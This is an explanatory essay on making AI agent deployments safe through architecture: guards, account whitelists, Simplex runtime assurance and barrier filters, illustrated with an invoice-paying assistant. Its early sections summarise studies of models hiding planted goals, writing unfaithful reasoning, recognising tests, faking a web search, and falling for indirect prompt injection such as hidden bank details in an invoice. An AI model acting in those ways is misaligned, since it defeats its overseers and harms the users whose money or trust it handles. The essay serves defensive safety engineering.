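# Designing AI deployments whose safety does not depend on open questions about model behaviour

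## Safety claims that do not rest on how a model behaves

Companies increasingly let AI models act as well as answer questions. A language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. When it is connected to a mailbox, a database and other software, it is called an agent. Nobody wrote the rules the model follows. Training adjusted billions of numerical weights until its outputs scored well, and researchers cannot yet use those weights to predict reliably what it will do. A deployment consists of the model, the software that carries out its requests, the permissions it holds, the data it sees and the people who review its work. Engineers can try to make the model itself safe. They can also try to design the rest of the deployment, called its architecture, so that safety holds even if the model behaves badly. How far they can rely on architecture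 for safety is an open question.

Suppose an assistant reads a company's mail and pays its invoices. It opens each message that suppliers send to the accounts address, finds the amount, the due date and the bank account, compares them with the original order, and sends a transfer request to the payment system. Before switching it on, the finance director wants to be sure that it will never pay an account nobody has approved.

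Two different facts could justify that sentence. The developer may have trained the model to pay only approved accounts, repeated the rule in its standing instructions, and watched it comply in ten thousand trial runs. Or the payment system may keep its own list of approved accounts and reject transfers to any other account, whatever the assistant sends. If the director relies on the training, she has to assume that the model will keep doing what it did in the trials. An assumption like this, which is true only if the model behaves in a certain way, is a behavioural premise. If she relies on the payment system's check, she needs no such premise, because a transfer to an unapproved account would fail even if the assistant misread an invoice, fell for a forged one, or pursued some goal of its own.

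The check also covers less than the training is meant to cover. A well-trained model might avoid paying a supplier twice, or notice a bill from an approved supplier for goods that never arrived, but the check does not prevent either error.

### What nobody can yet establish about a model

An open behavioural question is one about how a learned model will act that present methods cannot answer with the confidence the model's use requires. Because the required confidence depends on the use, a model with access to a bank account leaves many such questions open, while one that recommends films leaves hardly any.

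The most alarming possibility is that a model pursues a goal it does not disclose. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measures how well auditors find hidden behaviours that were planted deliberately. It uses 56 copies of an open model, each trained to have one of 14 such behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and then trained not to confess it. An investigating agent questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. These included the right answer in 35.5 per cent of runs when the agent used ordinary conversation, and in 58.0 per cent when it used the best auditing tool. The agent was a small model on a limited budget, so a stronger one would presumably do better. But it knew that there was something to find. An auditor of the invoice assistant would not know that, and would have no answer key to show when the search was complete.

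Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but a reader cannot always take that text at face value. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of odd behaviours by editing the prompt and seeing whether the behaviour went away. One model misdescribed a short function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the experimenters renamed two parameters. When they ran the same procedure on models that reason in writing, they found many behaviours whose cause a reader could not easily predict from the visible reasoning. Three tools that read a model's internal activations did not help predict which edits would change the behaviour. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes a case that would be a problem for anyone monitoring the reasoning. On source documents of one kind, a Claude model argued responsibly in 65.1 per cent of its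 traces that the source was misinformation, then produced an output unfaithful to that source.

The evidence here is mixed, though. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers deleted single steps from models' written reasoning. In general-purpose models, the deleted step was necessary to the answer less than 18 per cent of the time. In o4-mini, which OpenAI trained specifically to reason, the figure was 74 to 88 per cent on five of six tasks. So some models' answers do depend on their written reasoning, at least on some tasks. That is encouraging, but it falls well short of guaranteeing what the assistant's notes will reveal when it matters.

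If a model can tell a test from real use, its good behaviour in the test may be weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed twelve models transcripts from both sources and asked them to tell the two apart. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. A model may have this ability without using it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. The same paper reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model because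 the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder.

An assistant that opens mail from strangers is exposed to prompt injection, in which text the model reads makes it follow someone other than its user. For example, an invoice could include a line in tiny type giving "updated" bank details and an instruction to use them at once. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models this way. In nearly all the scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model's final reply also left the user unaware of it. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent of attempts.

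Contestants could read the preceding conversation and knew which action to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may resist better. But successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, and sending an email costs almost nothing. If each attempt succeeded independently at the lowest of those rates, an attacker would have a better than even chance of at least one success after about 140 messages. The organisers have since repeated the contest several times, up to August 2026 according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The harms that contestants try to cause include unintended financial transactions.

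Finally, a model may behave differently after even a mundane change in conditions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting method from OpenAI in which an unreleased model writes the next reply in real conversations with an older model, each cut off after a user's message. For misbehaviours whose frequency changed noticeably, the forecasts got the direction right 84 per cent of the time. But one forecast was far too low. The new model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, and this happened 21 times as often in real use as in the simulation (35.2 against 1.7 per 100,000). The main cause seems to have been a mismatch between the simulated and production set-ups, although the model's job and kind of user had not changed. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot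 Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) generalises the point by writing behaviour as a function of the model's weights, the software around it and the context of use. A test that holds two of these fixed cannot support a claim about all three.

Most of these failure rates are low, and some of the studies looked for failures under conditions that made them more likely, so the evidence does not suggest that the invoice assistant would probably steal. But the finance director said "never", and an engineer could not honestly say that about the model based on this evidence.

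### The claim, stated exactly

A policy is the rule by which a model turns what it has seen into its next output. Every model follows some policy, even if nobody can describe it. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, formally define a policy as a mapping from the agent's context to its next action, where the context is the original input plus every result its tools have returned so far.

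Write π for a policy and Π for a set of policies. Let A be the architecture and E the environment, which takes in the suppliers, their mail and anyone who wishes the company ill. Let "harm" stand for one precisely described event, say a transfer to an unapproved account during the coming year. The safety claim is then:

for every π in Π, P(harm | π, A, E) ≤ ε

This means that whichever policy in the set the model follows, the probability of that harm under architecture A in environment E is at most ε. The engineers fix A first, and the bound must then hold for every policy in the set, including one designed with full knowledge of A to defeat it. E is also part of the claim. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about testing, where the users and conditions behind a measurement are part of what is being claimed.

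Suppose Π contains every policy that can send requests to the payment system. Then the bound applies without anyone having to answer the open questions about the model's behaviour. It covers a model that has a hidden goal, behaves well only during tests, obeys whoever wrote the last email, or goes wrong when the office changes its invoice template, because each of these models follows some policy in Π. The model's account of its own reasoning need not be true either, because the argument never uses it as evidence. The assistant is therefore an untrusted component, meaning that the safety argument assumes nothing about its behaviour beyond the form of its outputs.

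At the opposite extreme, Π contains only the policy that training produced. The claim is then only as good as someone's knowledge of that policy, as it is for the director who relies on ten thousand trial runs. Every restriction that shrinks Π is an assumption about the model's behaviour, so a claim that covers a wider Π rests on fewer such assumptions.

In most real arrangements, safety depends partly on how the model behaves. Suppose the company has no account list, but a clerk reviews every transfer and has caught 99 per cent of the bad ones in the past. If the assistant sends at most one bad request per thousand, then at most about one payment in 100,000 goes wrong. This estimate rests on two premises about the assistant's behaviour. The first is the rate of bad requests. The second, which is easier to miss, is that those requests resemble the ordinary mistakes the clerk is used to catching.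 An assistant that writes a persuasive covering note for each bad transfer might get past her far more often. Without both premises, the clerk's record gives no useful bound, but that is not a reason for the company to do without her.

Enlarging the set of policies Π can raise the worst case but never lower it, so an engineer who wants to trust the model less without raising ε must tighten the architecture. This makes the assistant somewhat less useful. With the account list in place, for example, even an honest invoice from a new supplier has to wait until a person approves the account.

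*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves a claim of this kind for every action a model can send through a fixed interface, and sorts guarantees in a similar way. An empirical guarantee covers the inputs that somebody tried, a distributional guarantee covers inputs drawn from a stated distribution, and a universal guarantee covers every possible action. The paper classes red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and the monitoring of written reasoning as empirical, and safety training as distributional at most. This ranks guarantees by their coverage, not their usefulness. For example, a universal guarantee about account numbers does not replace a model that usually notices fraud.

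### The premises that stay

A safety claim with no premises about the model's behaviour still depends on other things working correctly, and together these make up its trusted base. For the claim about approved accounts, the trusted base includes the payment system's code, the list, the safeguards that stop the assistant from editing the list, and the people who add names to it. It also includes effect exclusivity, the premise that every effect the model can cause passes through the boundary being enforced. The boundary is the interface through which a model's outputs become effects in the world. Effect exclusivity fails if, for example, the assistant can also log in to the bank's website with a password that somebody emailed to the accounts address, because it could then pay accounts that are not on the list.

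Moon and Varshney list what their own proof takes on trust: the rule itself, the match between their mathematical description and the running software, the proof checker, the compiler, and a small piece of code that passes on the model's requests. The proof does not rely on the model, its prompts or its training, so the company could replace the model and keep the argument, provided the new one used the same interface.

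Premises about software sometimes turn out to be false. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a flaw in the core of the Linux operating system that let ordinary programs gain extra privileges and went unnoticed for nearly a decade. During that time, any argument that relied on the operating system to keep those programs apart had a false premise.

Premises about sensors can fail more visibly. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how an Uber self-driving car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, then other, then a vehicle again, then a bicycle, then unknown, and because the label kept changing, it never worked out where she was heading. A flawless rule against driving into people would not have helped, because the software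 had not reliably identified a person for the rule to apply to. The invoice assistant's nearest equivalent is the supplier database. If someone enters a fraudster's account number there, the payment system will approve payments to that account.

People can be fooled too, for instance by a confident caller asking to change a supplier's details. The specification, the precise statement of what the system must or must not do, may also not match what its writers meant. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) observes that recent enforcement systems give strong guarantees only if the rule they enforce is correct, and that ordinary-language rules are often translated into formal ones by a language model whose output nobody validates. The safety argument can then depend on an assumption about model behaviour again, even though the specification was meant to remove it.

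These premises are not always true, but they are preferable because engineers have long experience of checking them. A payment system that compares account numbers with a list is small, its developers can explain why it works, other people can read the code, and when it breaks, someone can usually find and fix the fault. The same is not yet true of how a language model tends to handle invoices.

### Why more testing does not close the questions

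Testing the assistant for longer would give the company only limited assurance. Bloomfield and Rushby explain why with figures from aviation. Rules for commercial aircraft require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the whole operational life of all airplanes of a type. That life is between about 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the target is roughly one failure in 10^9 hours. If engineers test a system for n hours without seeing a failure, and know nothing else about it, the best they can predict is about an even chance of another n hours without failure. To support the aviation target by testing alone, they would need about 10^9 hours, or 115,000 years. With a thousand copies running side by side, they would still need more than a century.

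The even odds follow from assuming that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and that all rates seem equally plausible before the test. After t hours without a failure, the probability of a further s hours without one is then t/(t + s), which equals one half when s = t.

By the same formula, even an invoice assistant would need a lot of testing, though it does not need an airliner's safety record. Suppose it makes 50,000 payments a year. After 50,000 faultless trial payments, there is about an even chance that it will make no transfer to an unapproved account in its first real year. Raising that chance to 99% would take around five million faultless trial payments.

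That calculation assumes no prior knowledge of the system, and Bloomfield and Rushby explain how aircraft makers can justify more confidence from the same amount of testing. If engineers already have strong reasons to think that a system contains no faults (their example is 95 per cent confidence), then n hours without failure make it likely that 10n more will follow. Makers can also build confidence in stages. Only a few aircraft fly in the first year, so confidence over 10^5 hours may be enough at first, and 10,000 hours of testing can provide it. Each year of service then supports confidence in the next. But the engineers' initial confidence comes from understanding how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that developers can justify such confidence in learned components, because they arrive at the behaviour by experiment and cannot explain it in the detail that assurance demands.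 On this view, the same amount of testing supports less confidence in a learned component.

All of these numbers also depend on the assumption that trials resemble real use. Williams and colleagues asked a GPT-5.2 model to sort transcripts from several well-known kinds of test, and it classified between 98.9 and 100 per cent of them as tests, compared with only 5.38 per cent of real conversations. A policy that behaves well when the input looks like a test and badly otherwise would pass any number of trials. There is no evidence that the assistant follows such a policy, but the trials cannot rule it out.

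The simulation method that Williams and colleagues propose is the best answer so far to this objection. Models replying to genuine conversations showed far fewer signs of test awareness, at rates within 2.6 times those of real traffic on all three measures. Williams and colleagues also made progress with agents that use tools, where the simulator has to invent the replies of a database or server. With enough supporting material, a second model did no better than chance at telling the real record from the simulated one. For common misbehaviour, the method looks like a large improvement on handwritten tests.

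Simulating conversations from old traffic is much less useful for finding rare disasters, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has a little under a 10 per cent chance of appearing even once in a million simulated ones. Old traffic also cannot include an email that a fraudster writes later, after studying how this particular assistant works.

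Franco and Gershenson prove that there is no general method for deciding whether an agent is safe by analysing its policy instead of sampling it. They consider agents that can have an ordinary computer run programs, and construct one that first runs a program p and then, if p ever finishes, runs a harmful program q. This agent does harm exactly when p finishes. Deciding whether an arbitrary program finishes is the halting problem, which no algorithm solves in every case, so no algorithm can decide in every case whether an agent is safe. With limits on memory and running time, an algorithm can decide every case in principle, but the computation is intractable in general.

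The theorem is about methods that work for all agents, and it does not rule out a proof about one agent behind one narrow interface. Franco and Gershenson also warn that whitelists will always be imperfect. That seems right for programs, because a harmful program has endlessly many equivalents that look different. An account number is much easier to judge, because the payment system only has to compare it with the entries on a list, and that comparison always finishes.

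### From dependability to trustworthiness

Bloomfield and Rushby place approaches to assurance along a spectrum, according to how much credit the argument gives to the AI. The setting for that argument is an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. At the pure "dependability" end, the case takes no credit for the good behaviour of any learned component. At the pure "trustworthiness" end it takes full credit, on the strength of how developers have trained, analysed, tested or restricted the model. (Developers also test their safeguards against a model that they presume to be hostile, which is a separate practice and shows how well the safeguards withstand the attacks that somebody thought to try.)

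In the formal claim, moving towards dependability means widening Π. The account list is at the dependability end, trial runs alone are at the other, and the clerk who is good at catching ordinary mistakes is in the middle. A single deployment can have different positions for different harms. For example, the company might not rely on the model at all to keep money out of unapproved accounts, but rely on it quite a lot to notice that an invoice describes goods nobody ordered.

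In their 2025 paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby favour the dependability end and urge engineers to pursue "safe use of AI" in preference to "safe AI". But they accept that pure dependability is often out of reach. A self-driving car has to recognise other road users before it can follow any rule about avoiding them, and nobody knows how to make it recognise them well without machine learning. A simple emergency brake needs less perception, and engineers can assure it by conventional means, but it brakes abruptly and does not cover every kind of accident. As a compromise, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest building in layers. A learned component can monitor the main system, a simpler component can monitor that one, and so on down to a component simple enough for engineers to understand completely.

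## Guards that override an untrusted controller

Long before language models were deployed, control engineers needed ways to use components whose safety they could not guarantee. The component that concerned them was the controller, the part of a machine that decides, often many times a second, how hard to brake or which way to steer. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) traces the standard solution to Lui Sha and colleagues, who proposed the Simplex architecture in 1994. They wanted to test new and complicated controllers on equipment where a mistake would be dangerous.

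The architecture has four parts. An advanced controller does the job well, but nobody has proved that it is safe. A backup controller does something much simpler, such as braking to a halt. A monitor tracks the machine's state, meaning its position, speed and anything else that affects what can happen next. Switching logic selects which controller's command reaches the brakes and motors. The monitor and the switching logic form the guard. In the safety argument, the advanced controller is untrusted and everything else belongs to the trusted base.

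Engineers call this approach runtime assurance, and it works the same way whether the advanced controller is a neural network or a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student F-16 pilot who passed out during a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS, an automatic ground collision avoidance system, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the desert. The designers of Auto GCAS had to predict whether the aircraft could still pull up in time, not what an unconscious pilot would do with the controls.

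### The recoverable set

A guard that waits until the machine is about to break a safety rule usually acts too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The guard therefore needs a stricter test than whether the rule holds now.

The recoverable set contains every state from which the backup controller could take over and keep the machine within the safety rule forever. At every step, the guard predicts which states the machine could be in one step later if it followed the advanced controller's command. If all of these states are in the recoverable set, the guard lets the command through. Otherwise it sends the backup controller's command.

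Safety follows by induction. Suppose the machine is in the recoverable set at some step. If the guard passes the advanced controller's command, the next state is in the set, because the guard checked that it would be. If the guard sends the backup's command, the next state is also in the set, because a backup that can keep the machine safe forever from one state can also do so from the state its first command produces. So a machine that starts in the set stays there, and it never breaks the rule because no state in the set does.

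The proof does not depend on how the advanced controller chooses its commands. The set of policies Π in the safety claim can therefore include every policy that sends commands through the guard, even one designed to crash the machine. The remaining premises concern the sensors, the prediction, the backup controller, the hardware that carries out its commands, and the guard's ability to finish each check on time. Where motion is continuous, the rule must also hold between checks.

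The account list in the invoice example is the easiest kind of guard because its backup, leaving the money where it is, is possible at any time before a transfer goes out. Machines with momentum are harder to guard because they cannot stop instantly.

### A braking example

For example, suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s (72 km/h). It can brake at up to 5 m/s² and accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and the guard runs a check every 0.1 seconds. The backup controller brakes as hard as possible, so a car moving at speed v stops in v²/(2 × 5) metres. A state is recoverable if the obstacle is at least that far away, which is 40 metres at 20 m/s.

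But the guard has to act before the car is 40 metres away, because it checks only once per period. In the next 0.1 seconds the advanced controller might accelerate as hard as the engine allows:

- distance travelled in the period: 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² ≈ 2.0 m
- speed at the end of the period: 20 + 3 × 0.1 = 20.3 m/s
- distance needed to stop from that speed: 20.3²/10 ≈ 41.2 m

The guard must therefore act while the car is still at least about 43.2 metres from the obstacle. If it can read the proposed command as well as the car's state, it can sometimes wait a little longer. For example, it can accept a command to coast for the next period if the car is at least 42 metres away.

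These distances are correct only if the figures used to calculate them are. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². If the guard let the car continue until the last acceptable moment, the car would hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s, even though the guard had followed its rule exactly. The guard must also act earlier if it checks less often. If it ran only every half second, it would have to act by 56.6 metres.

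Hobbs and colleagues recommend allowing for such errors by including bounded disturbances in the model and requiring the machine to stay safe under all of them. This makes the recoverable set smaller and the guard more cautious. They present runtime assurance as a way to increase confidence in safety, but they think engineers still need some confidence in the advanced controller. That seems sensible because, although the proof does not depend on that confidence, a controller that normally brakes early may be the only protection left if one of the proof's premises is false.

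For the car, a short formula gives the recoverable set. For more complicated machines, engineers often cannot find such a formula, or can find one only for a small part of the set. Instead, the guard can simulate the backup manoeuvre during operation and check that it ends in a known safe state, such as standing still. Aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so their manoeuvres might end in a holding circle. Longer simulations let the guard accept more states, but predictions further ahead are less accurate.

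### Changing a command as little as possible

A Simplex guard can apply only the advanced controller's command or the backup's. Near the edge of the recoverable set, it may switch repeatedly between the two. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this switching can wear out equipment, and that passengers would dislike a car whose only intervention was full braking. One remedy is to keep the backup in control until the machine is far from danger. Another is a safety filter, which replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one.

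To build a filter, engineers describe the safe region with a function h of the machine's state. The function is positive inside the region and zero at its edge. The filter then accepts only commands that satisfy the control-barrier condition:

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under the command, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition lets h fall no faster than α(h). This limit shrinks to zero as the machine approaches the edge, where h may not fall at all, so the machine cannot leave the region. Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the advanced controller's command.

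For the car, let d be the distance to the obstacle and u the acceleration. A suitable function is h = 10d − v², which is zero when the car has exactly enough room to stop. Its rate of change is −2v(5 + u). If α(h) = kh for some positive constant k, the condition becomes:

u ≤ −5 + k(10d − v²)/(2v)

With k = 0.5 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the filter allows full acceleration as long as the obstacle is at least 104 metres away. At 80 metres it forbids any acceleration, at 60 metres it requires braking at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 40 metres it requires full braking. A larger k delays the intervention and makes it more abrupt. With k = 5, the filter would allow full acceleration until the obstacle was 46.4 metres away. These figures assume that the filter acts continuously, so a filter that runs every 0.1 seconds needs an extra margin for the same reason as the switching guard.

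The designer must choose h so that some available command always satisfies the condition. In the example, full braking always does, because it makes dh/dt zero. The more obvious choice, h = d, would not work, because the distance changes at a rate of −v whatever the acceleration is at that instant, so the condition would not limit the command. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the main difficulty of the method is finding a large region in which the available commands can always keep the machine.

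Guards can also protect a machine while its controller is still learning. In reinforcement learning, a controller improves by trying actions and receiving rewards, and some of those actions will be bad. Researchers often call a guard that blocks dangerous actions during training a "shield". The safety proof covers the learner and the shield together, so engineers who remove the shield after training lose the guarantee.

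### When nobody can prove the backup safe

The original Simplex architecture requires engineers to prove in advance that the backup controller works, which can be difficult if the controller does anything more complicated than stopping. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. (CPS are cyber-physical systems, or machines controlled by software.) The backup controller proposes plans, and a decision module checks each plan before relying on it. The decision module always stores one plan that it has already found to be safe.

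Each step goes as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller proposes a plan, which is a sequence of commands that begins with the advanced controller's command.
3. The decision module predicts what would happen if the machine carried out the whole plan and then repeated its last command forever. If the machine would stay safe throughout, the module stores this plan in place of the old one. Otherwise it keeps the old one.
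4. The module sends the first command of the stored plan to the machine and removes it from the plan, unless it is the only command left.
5. The machine moves to its next state, and the cycle starts again.

The safety proof is again an induction, this time on the claim that the stored plan is always safe from the machine's current state. The engineers must supply a safe plan at the start. After that, the module replaces the stored plan only with another safe one, and carrying out the first command of a safe plan leaves the rest of it safe. If the backup controller, which could be a neural network, were wrong every time, the module would follow its stored plan to the end and then keep repeating the last command.

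This proof would also hold for a decision module that rejected every new plan, but the machine would then never get anything done. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem about when the advanced controller keeps full control. Its commands must always leave the machine in a state from which a safe plan exists. The backup controller must find such a plan whenever there is one, and the decision module must accept every safe plan it receives. The first two conditions are assumptions about how the controllers behave, but if either fails, the machine gets less done and remains safe.

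The same is true of delays. When the decision module cannot finish a check in time, it abandons the check and uses the stored plan. Mehmood and colleagues say this reduces a hard proof problem to the problem of making software fast enough.

### Experiments with two unproven controllers

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in simulation, first with robots that start around a circle and must cross to the opposite side. Both controllers planned by solving an optimisation problem, and the researchers made them unreliable by stopping the solver early. At step 11 of a run with seven robots, the backup controller produced a plan in which two paths crossed. The decision module rejected it, and the stored plan kept the robots apart. In a harder run with 12 robots, the module rejected proposals ten times. All the robots still reached their targets, and the closest any two came was 1.724 units,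 just above the permitted minimum of 1.7.

The second test used simulated F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. The advanced controller sent each one straight across, which would have caused a collision. The backup used neural networks that compress the large lookup table of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. That system's designers mainly considered encounters between two aircraft, so the researchers had each F-16 run a separate copy for each of the others.

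With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other, below the accepted 500-foot limit for a near collision. Black-Box Simplex, set to keep them 1,500 feet apart, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone allowed a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart. With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the minimum distance was 5,342 feet under the networks alone and only 1,600 feet under Black-Box Simplex. The aircraft under Black-Box Simplex therefore flew much closer to the advanced controller's direct routes.

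These results show that the algorithm can build a safe system from two controllers that each make serious mistakes. They are weaker evidence about real aircraft, because the decision module made its predictions with the same simulator that stood in for the aircraft. For the robots, a version of the check that allowed for noisy sensors and outside disturbances took at most about two milliseconds. The aircraft simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so one processor simulating 15 aircraft in turn would cover less than eight seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions. Checking many useful plans would probably require simulating more flight than that, so a real system might need faster code or more processors to avoid falling back on its stored plan too often.

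### Experiments on physical machines

Nesti and colleagues built two Simplex systems on real hardware. In both, a hypervisor (software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines) separated the neural network from the guard and the backup controller. The network's virtual machine had no direct access to the motors.

The first machine was an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor keeps moving its base. A small neural network with 769 adjustable parameters balanced it, with a conventional controller as backup. The researchers estimated the recoverable set and defined an index that was 0 when the pendulum was perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated set. The guard switched to the backup when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network only after the index had fallen below 0.1. The guard also checked that the network was still sending fresh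 commands, so the safety argument did not depend on those commands arriving on time. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network began to lose control of it, and the backup restored its balance.

The induction proof requires a guard to check the predicted next state, but this guard checked only the current one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee needs the prediction. They left it out because the computer had little time to spare, their estimate of the recoverable set was cautious, and no single command had carried the pendulum beyond recovery in their experiments. That may well be adequate for a laboratory pendulum, but the proof for every possible command no longer applies, and the experimental evidence covers only the commands this network happened to send.

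The second machine was a wheeled rover that drove along a corridor about 20 metres long. The guard measured distances with laser pulses (lidar) and processed the measurements without any learned component. As the rover came closer to an obstacle, the guard limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the guard triggered a stop within 0.1 seconds. In a simulated attack on the network's side of the computer, the researchers doubled the speeds the network could request. The rover still finished the course, and the guard limited its speed when it came too near the walls.

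One detail of the rover's design weakens the result. The corridor was only about two metres wide, and cautious limits at the sides would have stopped the rover constantly, so the researchers made the side zones smaller. They reasoned that the network could never command more than 1 m/s. That assumption depended on the untrusted side of the computer, and their simulated attack made it false. The rover avoided the walls in the run they report, but the argument for the smaller zones did not cover that run. They could have fixed this by enforcing the 1 m/s limit on the guard's side.

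In a preprint of the same work, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) describe the drawbacks of the separation. On the rover, the guard's side needed two of the four processor cores. Each sensor and motor connection had to be assigned to one side or the other, which took the researchers several attempts. Communication between the two sides was quick enough for the rover, which acts every 100 milliseconds, but delays took up a much larger share of the pendulum's four-millisecond cycle.

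### Guards that depend on learned perception

The information the guards needed in these experiments was available without machine learning. Sensors measured the pendulum's angles, and the rover's guard received distances to the nearest surfaces. A guard for a car in city traffic also has to track other road users, which currently requires machine learning.

Bloomfield and Rushby divide a self-driving car into a perception system, which builds a model of the car's surroundings, and an action system, which uses this "world model" to plan the car's actions. Engineers can write conventional software that checks every planned action against the world model. But if the world model leaves out a pedestrian, the software will approve a path that hits her.

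In the Uber crash in Arizona, the sensors detected the victim, but the car's label for her kept changing. One reason was that the car switched priority between its cameras, radar and lidar when combining their data. The individual systems were also inconsistent. The victim was walking with a bicycle, and the lidar classification alternated between "vehicle" and "other" for about a second, settled on "bicycle", then changed to "unknown" and back in the last 1.5 seconds. A guard that relied on the same world model would have had no predicted path for the victim to check against the car's path.

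Bloomfield and Rushby consider Uber's method of combining sensors particularly poor. They say developers now use better methods, but that nobody knows how to assure those either. Researchers can prove for some networks that small changes in the input will not change the output, but these proofs do not yet scale to a self-driving car's object detector. Even if they did, they would not show that the detector recognises pedestrians, because it could consistently fail to do so.

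The same problem can affect the invoice assistant. Checking the account list only requires comparing numbers, but a guard that blocked payment for undelivered goods would have to interpret delivery notes. If it used a language model to do so, one forged note might mislead both the assistant and the guard.

### Seven ways to arrange the parts

Bloomfield and Rushby compare seven architectures for systems with learned perception. In their comparison, an "action guard" is conventional software that checks planned actions against a world model built by learned perception. A "backup guard" is also conventional, but it has its own simple sensing and uses no machine learning.

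| Architecture | Protection around the learned system | Can engineers assure it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No |
| 2 | A backup guard | Yes, if its coverage and its interventions are acceptable |
| 3 | An action guard that uses the main system's world model | No, because an error in the world model misleads the guard too |
| 4 | An action guard that uses the main system's world model, and a backup guard | Yes, because of the backup guard |
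| 5 | An action guard with a separate world model from a different learned perception system | No, because the guard's own world model may be the wrong one |
| 6 | An action guard that shares one world model with the main system, built by several different learned perception systems | Weakly |
| 7 | The protection in architecture 6, and a backup guard | Yes, because of the backup guard |

Architecture 2 is enough for some jobs. An unmanned aircraft that must stay within a permitted area needs only conventional navigation and guidance systems to find its position and turn it back. In city traffic, however, a backup guard without machine learning amounts to a simple emergency brake, which would sometimes brake unnecessarily.

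Architecture 6 is meant to improve the world model itself. The argument for it is that different perception systems tend to make different mistakes, but nobody has a feasible way to confirm that their failures are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby favour a method in which the car uses its world model to predict what its sensors should register next, and corrects the model when the prediction is wrong. If a vehicle ahead suddenly vanished, for example, the software might infer that a second vehicle had blocked the view, and change lanes as a precaution. They note that this method could fail if the perception system could not recognise white trucks against clouds. The system would neither predict nor detect such a truck, so it would register no error before the collision.

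Architectures 4 and 7 put a crude backup guard that engineers can assure behind a more capable guard that they cannot. Suppose the main system misclassifies a solid object in the road as an empty cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The more capable guard might detect an unidentified obstruction early enough to change lanes. If it did not, the backup guard would brake hard. The safety claim rests on the backup guard alone, while the learned layers keep emergency stops rare enough for passengers to tolerate. Nuclear power stations use a similar arrangement. An ordinary control system runs the plant, a second system keeps it within safe limits, and a third can shut it down. Engineers rely on the third for safety, but shutdowns are disruptive and expensive, so they use the second to make them less frequent.

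The learned layers can still affect safety indirectly, because people switch off guards that annoy them. One pilot told researchers studying Auto GCAS that a single unnecessary intervention would probably lead pilots to disable it. Its designers accordingly ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. Similarly, if a car's owner can disable the backup guard, the safety claim depends on how often the learned layers trigger it, which is a premise about model behaviour.

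It is unclear whether a crude backup guard would have prevented the Uber crash. At 20 m/s, the car in the braking example has to start braking about 2.2 seconds before it would reach the obstacle, and Uber's sensors had detected something 5.6 seconds before impact. A guard that ignored labels and braked for any object in the car's path might therefore have had time. But the victim was crossing the road, and without an estimate of her path, the guard would have had to either wait until she was in front of the car or brake for everything near the edge of the road.

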